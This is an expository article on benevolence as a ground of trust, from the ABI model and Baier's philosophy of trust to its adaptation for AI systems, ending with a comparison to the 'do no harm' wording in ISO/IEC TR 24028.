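# Benevolence as a ground for trusting AI systems, and the "do no harm" principle

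## What is benevolence in a theory of trust?

In research on trust, benevolence is the quality people see in someone who wants to do good to them. It is one of three grounds for trust in the model that organisational researchers use most, alongside competence and adherence to acceptable principles. The model describes trust between people at work, such as an employee and a manager. Researchers and standards bodies have since applied the model to artificial intelligence (AI), and a 2020 technical report from the standards organisations ISO and IEC restates benevolence as respect for a "do no harm" principle. Judging this use of the concept requires knowing what benevolence meant between people and how much of their trust in each other it explains.

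Two terms recur throughout this literature. The trustor is the party who trusts, and the trustee is the party who receives the trust.

### From disposition to risk

Earlier writers had variously used "trust" to mean a personality trait, the reasons one person has to trust another, cooperation, or taking a risk. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) gave each of these a separate place in a sequence. Their account is known as the ABI model, after the initials of ability, benevolence and integrity.

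The sequence begins with the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable, general willingness to trust others that varies from person to person. An early questionnaire measured something close to it by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises". Propensity matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, although Mayer and colleagues also expect it to be the deciding factor later, when the evidence about the trustee is mixed.

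The trustor then judges the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the skills and competencies that give the trustee influence within a specific domain, so managers may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with the first call to a major customer. Benevolence means the trustee's concern for the trustor. Integrity means that the trustee adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. These three perceived qualities make up trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a matter of degree.

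Trust itself comes only after this. It is a willingness to be vulnerable to what the trustee does, in the expectation that the trustee will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. The trustor has not yet risked anything. A supervisor may be willing to let an employee run an important account and never do so. Handing over the account is a further step, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship". They propose that the trustor takes this risk if the level of trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation, and not otherwise. Perceived risk here covers the possible gains and losses and their likelihood, but not the trustor's view of the trustee.

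The outcome then changes how the supervisor sees the employee going into the next decision about whether to trust them. If the employee handles the account well, the supervisor thinks better of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on which seems to explain the success. If the employee damages the supervisor's reputation, the supervisor thinks less of those same qualities.

Several things that resemble trust fall outside this definition. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that gives employees no reason to bring bad news. Two colleagues may cooperate smoothly because a powerful manager would punish either of them for cheating, so neither is really at risk from the other. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to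 an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". People meet this condition so easily that readers may hardly notice it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude toward a person, whereas trustworthiness is a property of that person. Either can exist without the other, because people trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. The ABI model deals with trustworthiness as the trustor perceives it, and a trustor who sees benevolence in a trustee may be wrong.

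### Benevolence beside ability and integrity

Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants "to do good to the trustor, aside from an egocentric profit motive". Their example is a mentor who wants to help a protégé because of an attachment to that particular protégé, even though the mentor isn't required to help and gets no outside reward for it.

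The last clause of the definition excludes good treatment motivated only by profit. Earlier theorists had often listed the trustee's "intentions" or "motives" among the grounds of trust, but Mayer and colleagues found those words too broad, because a trustee's motives may include making money from the trustor. A salesperson who treats a customer well purely for the commission, for example, has not shown benevolence. A benevolent trustee may still benefit from the relationship, as when a mentor draws a salary and enjoys a good reputation for developing staff. On the natural reading, the protégé has to believe that the mentor would still have some desire to do them good without those advantages.

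Benevolence also differs from general decency because it is directed at a particular trustor. A manager with integrity deals fairly with all employees because the same principles apply to everyone, but that manager may be very benevolent towards one employee and not at all towards another. The distinction is old. Mayer and colleagues point out that Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, based a speaker's credibility on intelligence, character and goodwill towards the listener.

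The three qualities are separable, so a trustee can be strong in one and weak in another. Suppose the mentor is devoted to the protégé but has little sense of how the company works. The mentor may not know who should be told what, and may seriously damage the protégé's career without meaning to. The protégé would be unwise to follow this mentor's advice, because the mentor has high benevolence but low ability.

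The case of low integrity is less clear. Mayer and colleagues describe a capable manager who generally treats people badly but is attached to one employee and keeps giving that employee resources at others' expense. The employee has strong evidence of the manager's benevolence and might see no reason to doubt the manager's future behaviour. But the employee has also watched the manager mistreat everyone else, and may wonder how long the favour will last. Mayer and colleagues do not settle whether the employee will trust the manager, but they expect it to depend partly on the employee's own propensity to trust.

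In the reverse case, a manager who could become the employee's mentor has excellent ability and known integrity but no particular attachment to the employee. Telling this manager about a serious mistake is risky, because the manager could use the information in whatever way helps the company most without lying or breaking a promise. A benevolent manager might instead try to protect the employee from the consequences.

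Evidence about benevolence takes longer to collect than evidence about integrity. A newcomer can learn about a manager's integrity from other people, but can learn the manager's attitude to them only by dealing with the manager directly. So Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity affects trust most early in a relationship and that the effect of benevolence grows with time. The trustor may therefore have to accept some vulnerability, in something like blind faith, before finding out how the trustee will respond to it.

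Context can make this evidence less reliable in two ways. First, where an organisation controls its staff tightly, employees may attribute a manager's good conduct to the controls and so learn little about the manager from it. Second, employees who believe that a new supervisor shares their attitudes and preferences tend to see that supervisor as more benevolent, even before the supervisor has done anything to earn it. Perceived benevolence can therefore rise without any change in what the trustee wants.

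### How much does benevolence add?

The argument so far is conceptual and leaves open whether benevolence makes a measurable difference once people have judged someone's competence and principles. Colquitt, Scott and LePine tested this in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. They found 249 articles on trust among adults in task-focused settings and kept 119, which covered 132 independent samples.

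The original studies measured trust in three main ways. Some asked about positive expectations, such as how confident respondents were that a superior kept them frankly informed. Others asked about willingness to be vulnerable, such as whether respondents would be comfortable giving top management a problem critical to them without being able to monitor what happened. A third group asked about trust directly, with questions like "How much trust do you place in your superiors?" Colquitt and colleagues left some popular questionnaires out of the trust analyses because they mixed trust with judgments of ability, benevolence and integrity. Including them would have made any link between trust and those judgments partly circular.

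For benevolence, they drew on a five-item scale that Mayer and Davis had published in 1999. In four of the items, respondents rate how far the trustee is concerned with their welfare, gives importance to their needs and desires, looks out for what is important to them, and will go out of the way to help them. The remaining item is that the trustee "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me". Researchers therefore already measured avoiding harm as part of benevolence, though the other four items were about active concern.

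The table gives the main results. The first column of figures shows each quality's correlation with trust, corrected for unreliable measurement. The second shows its unique weight, which is how many standard deviations trust differs by when that quality differs by one standard deviation and the other three stay the same.

| | Correlation with trust | Unique weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 |
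| Benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .12 |

The correlation between benevolence and trust comes from 20 samples with 3,326 people. Taken alone, benevolence predicts trust about as well as ability or integrity does. When all three are considered together, its weight falls by more than half, to .26, because people who rate a trustee highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on the others. Benevolence correlates at .62 with ability and at .68 with integrity. Its weight is still statistically significant and larger than that of integrity.

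Based on the correlations that Colquitt and colleagues published, the four predictors together account for about 55 per cent of the variation in trust. Leaving out benevolence lowers that figure by roughly three percentage points, and leaving out ability lowers it by roughly eight (both calculated from the published figures). These drops are small for qualities that correlate so strongly with trust, because most of the predictive power is shared among the three qualities and cannot be assigned statistically to any one of them.

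The overlap between benevolence and integrity may come from the questionnaires or from the ideas themselves. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that respondents may find it hard to tell the two apart. They also observe that researchers on fairness at work count caring and concern as part of just treatment, which would make some of benevolence part of integrity. They still see a theoretical reason to separate the two, because integrity gives people a rational basis for expecting good conduct over the long term, while a trustee's care and support can create an emotional attachment. In their data, benevolence predicted employees' emotional commitment as well as their trust, with a unique weight of .20.

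The type of trust measure made little difference overall, except for benevolence. Benevolence correlated with trust at .79 in studies that used the word "trust" directly, compared with .59 in studies that measured positive expectations and .67 in those that measured willingness to be vulnerable. The everyday word may bring a person's goodwill to mind more readily than the researchers' definitions do, but the evidence is weak because the .79 figure comes from only four samples totaling 347 people.

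These findings call for caution. In many of the studies, the same respondents rated both the trustee's benevolence and their own trust in the trustee, which can inflate the correlation. Many also measured both at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether people trust those they find benevolent or find benevolent those they already trust. Nor can they test the proposal that benevolence matters more as a relationship matures. The trustees were also human leaders and co-workers, not AI systems.

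### Trusting and merely relying

Philosophers came to benevolence by asking how trust differs from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier observed that people can keep relying on others they no longer trust. Someone who learns that a poisoner has tampered with food in the local shop may have no choice but to keep buying there. They may rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep the shelves safe. Customers who trust the shopkeeper count on the shopkeeper wanting them not to come to harm. Baier allows that a customer can both rely on the shopkeeper and trust them, and that the shopkeeper's goodwill may last only as long as it doesn't interfere with profits.

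Baier distinguishes trust from other forms of reliance by its dependence on the other person's goodwill towards oneself. People can be dependable out of fear, habit or vanity, and a blackmailer depends heavily on the victim's reactions without trusting the victim. As a first approximation, she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and the definition also covers a lack of goodwill.

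When mere reliance fails, people may be disappointed, but when trust fails, they may also be betrayed or at least feel let down. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. He took his walks for his own reasons and had no obligation to help anyone tell the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of an alarm clock, which may disappoint the people who rely on it when it breaks but does not betray them. Someone whose friend passes on a secret, by contrast, can feel betrayed.

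Baier's goodwill and the ABI model's benevolence both concern the trustee's attitude to the trustor, and both exclude good treatment motivated only by the trustee's own profit. But Mayer and colleagues treat benevolence as one of several contributors to trust, and they accept that a meaningful amount of trust may develop where one of these falls short. An employee could trust a brilliant and scrupulous manager a good deal without believing that the manager cares about them. Baier, by contrast, holds that trust depends on at least minimal goodwill, and that an attitude without this dependence is only reliance. Other philosophers dispute that condition and propose self-interest or moral commitment instead.

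### When rules and monitoring run out

Baier also explains why goodwill matters so much in some situations and hardly at all in others. She analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with something valued. People entrust others with their children, their health or their letters because they cannot look after everything alone. Anyone who can look after these things can also damage them, and usually has some discretion about how to care for them.

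Even trivial errands involve discretion. A reader of Baier's paper suggested the case of a parent who sends a child to post an important letter, which seems to leave the child nothing to decide. Baier replied that mailboxes are sometimes sealed, as they were in Washington on Inauguration Day. The parent gave no instructions for this and is not there to give any, so the parent counts on the child to do the sensible thing and bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge.

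The example shows when trust depends on benevolence rather than on ability and integrity. If the parent could watch the errand, they could correct a mistake on the spot, and the child's attitude would make little difference to what happened to the letter. If a rule covered the sealed mailbox, the child would only need to understand the rule and follow it, which takes ability and integrity. With neither supervision nor a rule, the outcome depends on whether the child understands what the parent would want and cares about it. The employee who considers confessing a mistake is in the parent's position, because no rule governs how the manager uses the confession and the employee will probably not be in the room when the manager decides.

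In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Baier (1991) described trust as an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions. When we trust people, we let them decide how best to advance our welfare in some matter, and we wait before asking for an account. She therefore denied that trustworthiness is the same as mechanical dependability. A man who has given his bank a standing order for flowers on a certain date each year will never miss a birthday, but anyone who said "I can trust him to remember" would be speaking ironically. In her view, contributing to someone's good takes continual judgment, and an automatic arrangement involves none. She made a similar remark about a mother in a John Updike story who defends her child as reliably as "a well-programmed robot". The child comes to distrust her despite this protection, and goes on trusting the affectionate father who failed to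 catch him at the swimming pool.

More goodwill does not always make a better trustee, because a trustee also has to recognise the limits of what the trustor has handed over. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter means well but acts in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted him with the children, not with decorating the house.

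A trustor can reduce the risk of bad judgment or bad faith by watching and constraining the trustee, but beyond some threshold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trustor who does more of this trusts less. Without monitoring, the trustor may not recognize carelessness or bad faith. A surgeon or a plumber has to decide how to fix the problem, and the customer seldom knows enough to check the decision. Baier notes that if one of them acts carelessly, or deliberately against the customer's interests, they can present the result as an honest use of discretion that happened to turn out badly. The customer may then go on trusting the same person and give them the opportunity to do further harm.

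## What happens to benevolence when the trusted party is a machine?

The ABI model applies to a trustee that seems to act of its own will. Autopilots and mortgage-approval programs do not obviously meet that condition. Researchers applying the model to machines had little trouble with ability, because a machine can be good or bad at a task. Benevolence was harder to apply, because it concerns what the trustee wants for the trustor.

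Researchers have answered this question in four main ways. Some look at the purpose designers built the machine for, and others replace goodwill with how much the machine helps its users. A third group keeps the human concept and asks users whether the system cares about them. A fourth treats the technology and the organisation that uses it as one trustee, and looks for benevolence in the two together.

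### The designer's purpose

The problem came up in research on automation well before the current interest in AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on systems such as autopilots, ship navigation and industrial process control. Lee and See worried that people rely on such systems too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

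Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The ABI model instead defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into three kinds of information, using terms from a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray. Performance, which replaces ability, is what the automation does and how reliably. Process, which replaces integrity, is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose, which replaces benevolence, is why the designers built the automation. When Lee and See compared 14 earlier accounts of trust using these categories, they put loyalty, motives, concern and faith under purpose.

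Lee and See make this change because automation has no intentions of its own. They regard this as a basic obstacle, because loyalty and benevolence, the most central elements of trust between people, depend on the trustee's intentions. But designers build automation for a purpose, and on this view the machine embodies their intentions.

Lee and See change the meaning of benevolence twice. They first restate it as the extent to which the trustee's motivations agree with the trustor's. Agreement is less than goodwill, since a mentor may want a protégé promoted only to make the mentor's department look good. They then define purpose as the degree to which people are using the automation "within the realm of the designer's intent". A machine can meet that definition while working against someone. A speed camera does what its designers intended, but the drivers it catches have no reason to see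 goodwill in it. The difference hardly matters in a cockpit, because the pilots and the autopilot's designers both want the aircraft to arrive safely.

Purpose has one practical advantage over human benevolence, because someone can write it down. A new employee needs time to learn whether a manager cares about them. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and highly trusted its purpose from the start. Faith in the automation mattered early, and its dependability and predictability mattered later, the reverse of the order researchers had described for close human relationships. The weakness is that users have to take the description on trust. Lee and See note that whether users credit a machine with a good purpose often depends on whether anyone has told them what the designer intended.

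Purpose also has no counterpart to the way two people each know that the other is forming an opinion of them. In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See also describe, participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator, although the same automatic controller ran the pump in every case. These participants delegated more when they believed that others saw them as less trustworthy, while those who knew the controller was a machine showed no such pattern.

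*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies the idea of purpose to AI as "intention benevolence", the degree of benevolence behind the creation of the technology. It covers the intended use, such as serving users' values or a social good, and the intended compliance with requirements such as privacy and security. This is closer to the original concept than Lee and See's definition, because it concerns whether the creators meant well, not only whether people use the system as intended. Liao and Sundar say they are concerned with trust in the AI model, not in the company that produced it. That separation is hard to maintain here, because the term could describe only the intentions of the model's creators.

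They illustrate their approach with an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. The app's creators try to show their good intentions in several ways:

- They publish documentation that explains the intended use and the privacy protections.
- They display a certificate from the company's internal review board.
- They let patients choose which personal information to share.

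Patients in the example also trust the app because it looks sleek and gathers their symptoms through a chatbot. Liao and Sundar classify both features as irrelevant because neither reflects how trustworthy the underlying model is.

A company with bad intentions could publish much the same documentation. Liao and Sundar recognise this danger and draw on evolutionary psychology, where a signal is more reliable if it takes more resources than a dishonest sender can spare. They want the industry to prefer expensive evidence, such as audit trails and certification by established review boards, over evidence that is easy to produce, such as a single accuracy figure. They acknowledge that the expense could push smaller companies aside. Expensive evidence is also a better sign of a company's resources than of its good intentions, because a wealthy company can pay for an audit whatever it hopes to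 gain from its users.

Under European law, too, the maker states a system's purpose. The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The intended purpose helps to determine which legal duties apply, but it does not imply any goodwill. "Assessing the creditworthiness of mortgage applicants" is an intended purpose even if the provider cares only about the lender's profits.

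### Help in place of goodwill

Most earlier research on information systems treated trust as something between people, or between a person and a firm such as an online shop. In *Trust in a specific technology*, McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011) argued that people's trust in the technology itself also shapes their beliefs and behaviour, and they proposed separate concepts to measure it. Functionality replaces ability, reliability replaces integrity, and helpfulness replaces benevolence. Helpfulness is the user's belief that the technology provides adequate and responsive help, for example through the help function of a spreadsheet program.

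Replacing benevolence with helpfulness makes sense for a spreadsheet, which cannot decide to care about its user but can give clear or useless guidance. Users can also check helpfulness without guessing at anyone's motives. But in the ABI model, motives distinguished benevolence from good service. A betting site that gives prompt and accurate help to a customer who wants to deposit more money would score well for helpfulness, even though the customer might be better off if the help were worse.

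Helpfulness also overlaps with ability. A help function that gives sensible advice is doing a task well, so a high helpfulness rating may only reflect the program's competence. Between people, benevolence mattered most in situations that no rule or instruction covered. A conventional help function is least useful in those situations because its designers had to anticipate the questions.

The choice between human and technical concepts is less obvious for some products than for others. Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, pointed out that users could judge a social networking site by human qualities (benevolence, competence and integrity) or technical ones (helpfulness, functionality and reliability). *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) said that both sets of measures seemed workable and that it was unclear which to choose. Even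 if both produce usable data, they may not measure the same belief. Someone can find Facebook very helpful for keeping in touch with relatives and still doubt that it puts their interests first.

### Keeping the human concept

In *Trust in and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, Wang and Benbasat (2005) applied the human qualities of competence, benevolence and integrity directly to software. They measured shoppers' beliefs about whether an online recommendation agent, a program that suggests products to match a shopper's stated preferences, had these qualities. Benevolence meant that the agent cares about the shopper and acts in the shopper's interests.

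The justification is that people respond to computers socially. Lee and See cite experiments in which dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". Lee and See also expected people to attribute motives to automation more readily as it acquired human features such as speech. If shoppers already consider whether a recommendation agent is on their side, a questionnaire about helpfulness would miss part of what they believe.

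This approach is also faithful to the ABI model in one respect, because the model has always been about benevolence as the trustor perceives it. Researchers can therefore record what shoppers believe without claiming that the software wants anything. It is harder to say whether the shoppers are right. An employee who believes that a manager cares about them may be mistaken, but it is clear what the mistake would be. It is much less clear what would make the same belief about a recommendation agent true or false.

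The questionnaire can also direct attention away from the retailer. Suppose an agent asks a shopper thoughtful questions about photography and then recommends the camera with the highest profit margin. The shopper may rate the agent as benevolent because of the questions, but that rating doesn't cover the retailer, which chose how to rank the cameras.

### Can engineers build benevolence in?

Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, approached the problem from the engineering side. They wanted to know which machine-learning techniques support the qualities in the ABI model, and they grouped the techniques into four families:

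- Fairness technologies detect or prevent discrimination between groups of people.
- Explainability technologies make a system's results understandable to the people involved.
- Auditability technologies let regulators and other third parties monitor or challenge a system.
- Safety technologies keep a system working as intended when someone attacks it.

Toreini and colleagues add a fourth quality, predictability, to the ABI qualities, following Dietz and Den Hartog. They then match the families of techniques to three groups of influences on trust in technology, taken from Siau and colleagues, rather than to individual ABI qualities. Humane qualities concern the people who trust, including their personality, their culture and whether they can try the product out. Environmental qualities concern the task and the surrounding institutions, including whether an institution keeps its promises.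 Technological qualities concern how well the technology performs and whether users have enough information to understand its purpose and results. Toreini and colleagues use their own judgment to rate how much each family matters to each group. They connect fairness and explainability mainly with humane and environmental qualities, and safety mainly with technological ones.

None of the four families corresponds to benevolence. In discussing the collection of personal data, Toreini and colleagues associate benevolence with an honest declaration of good faith, and integrity with keeping to that declaration. They observe that people usually treat a trained model's algorithm as a black box and can judge it only by its results. People can therefore assess its benevolence only by assessing whoever developed or applied it. Toreini and colleagues consider trust on this basis hard to justify after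 scandals over personal data such as the one involving Facebook and Cambridge Analytica.

They also remark that ethical machine learning emphasises benevolence and gives too little weight to ability and integrity. On their account, the ethical debate focuses most on benevolence, the quality for which engineers have no dedicated technique.

Fairness is a comparison between people, so fairness techniques don't ensure benevolence, though they may look like the closest match for it. A lender that rejected every applicant would pass several tests of equal treatment without helping anyone.

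### The machine together with its organisation

If people can judge a system's benevolence only through the organisation behind it, that organisation can be counted as part of the trustee. Singh, a computer scientist, and Mayer, who developed the original ABI model with two colleagues, take this approach in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. They treat AI in use as part of a sociotechnical system, which consists of people and organisations as well as software and data. The idea of a sociotechnical system goes back to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of coal miners. For Singh and Mayer, benevolence depends on how well the technology and the organisation together take stakeholders' interests into account.

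They reject two alternatives. People who see AI as a purely technical object will find it difficult to attribute benevolence to it at all. Describing it as having beliefs and goals, an approach known as the intentional stance, makes the attribution easy but can mislead people, because it hides the part that other people and organisations play in how the system treats them.

Singh and Mayer see no need to extend the ABI model to cover the combined system. The model's authors said in 1996 that they had designed it for groups and organisations as well as individuals, and Singh and Mayer describe a sociotechnical system as "simply a technologically enhanced system of people".

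Singh and Mayer do change one part of the definition. The mentor in the original model was attached to a particular protégé, but a loan applicant usually has little more than a transactional relationship with the bank and none with its back-office software. They therefore adopt a definition that Hamm, Smidt and Mayer had used in a study of trust in the United States federal government, in which benevolence is the perception that the trustee cares about oneself "and others similar to oneself".

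Defining benevolence as care for people similar to the customer makes the concept usable for an organisation with millions of customers, but it leaves open which similarities count. A self-employed married applicant may find that a bank looks after married people but neglects the self-employed. A standing policy towards a group also resembles a principle, so this kind of benevolence is harder to separate from integrity than a mentor's affection is.

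Singh and Mayer set a stricter standard for benevolence. They discuss a meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues that defines trust as relying on influential others not to act in ways that damage one's well-being. Singh and Mayer consider a trustee with no prejudice against the trustor only neutral. To reach the upper end of the benevolence scale, the trustee must be seen as wanting to benefit the trustor.

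To put the framework into practice, they combine the three ABI qualities with four criteria from the US National Science Foundation, namely fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The result is a scorecard of 12 cells, each with questions for people to ask about a system. Their running example is a bank that uses AI to help decide on mortgages. In the benevolence row, an applicant would ask roughly the following:

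- Fairness: have the programmers set the AI up to get better at helping me or people like me?
- Ethics: does it look for mitigating circumstances behind a lapse in credit, or allow for immigrant and minority applicants who may have no relative to co-sign the loan?
- Accountability: does it try to correct problems that come to light?
- Transparency: does it disclose information that helps applicants, including with future applications, and avoid misleading them?

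These questions are more specific than a general promise to serve customers, and a bank could produce evidence on each. But all four are about "the AI", even though the framework treats benevolence as a property of the technology and the organisation together. Bank staff would have to investigate a complaint, approve a correction and decide what to tell a rejected applicant. Someone could complete the row by inspecting the software without examining how the bank responds.

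Singh and Mayer suggest that users could add up the results across rows or columns, but they also explain that a total could mislead because the three qualities interact. For example, if an organisation sets up a system to catch people who break a rule, those who expect to suffer from it will trust it less as its ability improves, yet a total that added points for ability would go up.

It can also be hard to tell which organisation to assess. Singh and Mayer give the example of a hire car: one company may build it, another own it, a customer operate it and a franchisee maintain it. They expect the same division for autonomous vehicles and would apply their criteria to each role. They do not say how a passenger should combine the assessments if a careful manufacturer sells to a careless hire company.

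### One mortgage system, four answers

Singh and Mayer's example of a bank can test all four approaches. In one version, the bank's AI favours married applicants over single ones. They give few other details, so suppose that a supplier built the software to predict whether applicants would repay, and that the bank then adjusted it to favour married people because it expected them to default less often. A married couple and a single woman with the same income and credit history apply for mortgages, and only the couple get one.

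| Where benevolence is located | Towards the couple | Towards the single applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose (Lee and See; Liao and Sundar) | Neutral, as the supplier had no aim concerning couples | Neutral, for the same reason |
| Helpfulness (McKnight and colleagues) | High if the application software guides them well | Equally high |
| The system itself (Wang and Benbasat) | Whatever the couple believe about it | Whatever she believes about it |
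| Technology and bank together (Singh and Mayer) | High | Low |

The designer's purpose is the same for everyone because the supplier never meant to favour anybody. If the supplier had built the preference in at the bank's request, the two versions of this approach would give different results. The bank would be using the software as its designers intended, which satisfies Lee and See's definition of purpose. Under Liao and Sundar's concept, the intention would count against the supplier, at least from the single woman's point of view. The intended purpose under the AI Act might be the same in both cases, since the software would still be assessing creditworthiness.

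Judging the software by its helpfulness does not reveal the preference. The online form may explain every question and answer the single woman's queries at once, and the bank may still refuse her. If only the bank's loan officers use the software, its helpfulness means how well it helps them, not the applicants.

The couple's and the woman's beliefs depend on what they know. She might rate the system as benevolent while a friendly chatbot is taking her details, then change her mind when a newspaper reports the preference for married applicants, even though the system treated her the same way throughout.

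Only the combined approach takes into account how the bank uses the software. Suppose a second bank uses the same program but asks staff to review all refusals of single applicants and reverse any that lack a good reason. Single people would have more reason to see benevolence in the second bank.

Even so, Singh and Mayer may be too generous when they describe the system as highly benevolent towards the couple. If the bank favours married people solely because it expects to lose less money on them, its motive is profit, which the 1995 definition excludes. The benefit the couple received is some evidence of goodwill, but they would need to know the bank's reasons to call it benevolent in the original sense.

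The case is most useful for separating benevolence from integrity, which overlapped heavily in the questionnaire data on human trustees. Singh and Mayer imagine a married couple who believe that banks should not discriminate against single people. This couple may see the system as high in benevolence towards them but low in integrity. Another couple, who think marriage is a fair reason for preference, would receive the same treatment and see no fault in the bank's integrity.

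If the single applicant shares the first couple's principles, she agrees with them that the bank lacks integrity, but she sees no benevolence towards herself. Her view of its integrity depends on whether she accepts the bank's principles, and her view of its benevolence on how the bank is disposed towards people like her.

Singh and Mayer also give the reverse case, in which a bank favours underrepresented groups to promote diversity. An applicant from outside those groups may approve of the policy and so think the bank has high integrity, but see little benevolence towards people like themselves.

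The same distinction affects what an engineer could achieve by repairing the first bank's system. Toreini and colleagues report several fairness conditions, one of which requires the same outcome for people whose unprotected characteristics are the same. If the bank treated marital status as a protected characteristic and enforced this condition, the couple and the single woman would get the same decision. The couple who objected to discrimination would have more confidence in the bank's integrity, but the bank would no longer be favouring them. The single woman would no longer be at a disadvantage, but by Singh and Mayer's standard she would have reached only the neutral point. She would have grounds to call the bank benevolent only if it did something more for her, such as looking into the reasons for an old missed payment.

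## How does ISO/IEC TR 24028 turn benevolence into "do no harm"?

ISO and IEC described benevolence in an AI system as respect for a "do no harm" principle, which is a lower standard than Singh and Mayer's.

The description appears in ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), or TR 24028, a 43-page technical report from SC 42, ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI. The report surveys what can weaken trust in AI systems, from poisoned training data to hardware faults, and what can strengthen it, from testing to product labels. It contains no requirements, so a company can't comply with it or breach it. SC 42 wrote it partly to help standards writers find gaps in existing standards. India later adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

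### Trust as confidence

SC 42 takes its definition of trust from ISO/IEC 25010, a 2011 standard on software quality, where trust is the degree to which a user or other stakeholder is confident that a system "will behave as intended". Unlike the ABI model, in which Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, the ISO definition does not require the person who trusts to have anything at stake.

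The definition also leaves open whose intentions count. In its discussion of robustness, SC 42 refers to proper operation "as intended by its developers", and developers may not have the user's interests in mind. For example, an online shop's software might raise prices for customers who seem to be in a hurry. A customer who knows this can be confident that the software will behave as intended, and so trust it in the ISO sense, but still have good reason to shop elsewhere.

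SC 42 also observes that people often trust a technology if they can predict what it will do, even if they cannot explain why. Mayer and colleagues argued that predictability alone is not enough for trust.

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Somebody must therefore be able to check it, whereas in the ABI model trustworthiness was what the trustor perceived, rightly or wrongly. The new definition suits qualities such as reliability, because a tester can run the same input twice and compare the outputs. Benevolence is much less suited to this kind of checking, since it was originally a belief about what another party wants.

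### The wording of clause 5.3

The ABI qualities appear in clause 5.3, in the middle of a discussion of software quality standards. Just before it, SC 42 describes three layers of trust, which it takes from a 2017 document by ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union:

- Physical trust concerns equipment such as sensors, and inspectors can establish it with measurements and checklists, as they do for a car.
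- Cyber trust concerns the security of the computing infrastructure, including who has access to the system and its data.
- Social trust depends on a person's way of life, beliefs and character.

People without technical knowledge often cannot see how an AI system works. SC 42 accepts that their social trust may then depend on someone explaining the system's behaviour to them rather than on an objective check of its performance. This fits poorly with SC 42's definition of trustworthiness, which requires verification.

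Clause 5.3 then offers ability, integrity and benevolence as a way to describe trustworthiness "from a societal perspective". SC 42 cites the 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues for this and does not list the 1995 paper that introduced the model. It explains the three terms as follows:

- Ability is the system's capability to do a specific task, such as finding a tumour in a medical image or recognising a person on surveillance video. Its attributes include robustness, safety and reliability.
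- Integrity is respect for sound moral and ethical principles, or the assurance that the system will not maliciously manipulate information. Its attributes include completeness, accuracy, certainty and consistency.
- Benevolence is "the extent to which the AI system is believed to do good". SC 42 adds that, "in other terms", this means how far the system respects the "Do No Harm" principle. It gives no attributes.

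SC 42 presents these explanations as examples of how the terms "are being interpreted today" for AI systems, but it doesn't say who interprets them this way or give a source for the "Do No Harm" principle. The report's separate clause of 49 numbered definitions includes neither benevolence nor "do no harm". Citing clause 5.3 as the ISO definition of benevolence therefore gives it more authority than SC 42 did.

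### Comparing the two descriptions

The table sets the 1995 definition of benevolence beside the wording of clause 5.3.

| | Mayer and colleagues | TR 24028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the belief | The trustor | Not stated |
| What the belief is about | The trustee wants to do good | The system does good |
| Who receives the good | The trustor | Not stated |
| Profit as the motive | Excluded | Not mentioned |
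| Second wording | None | The system respects "Do No Harm" |

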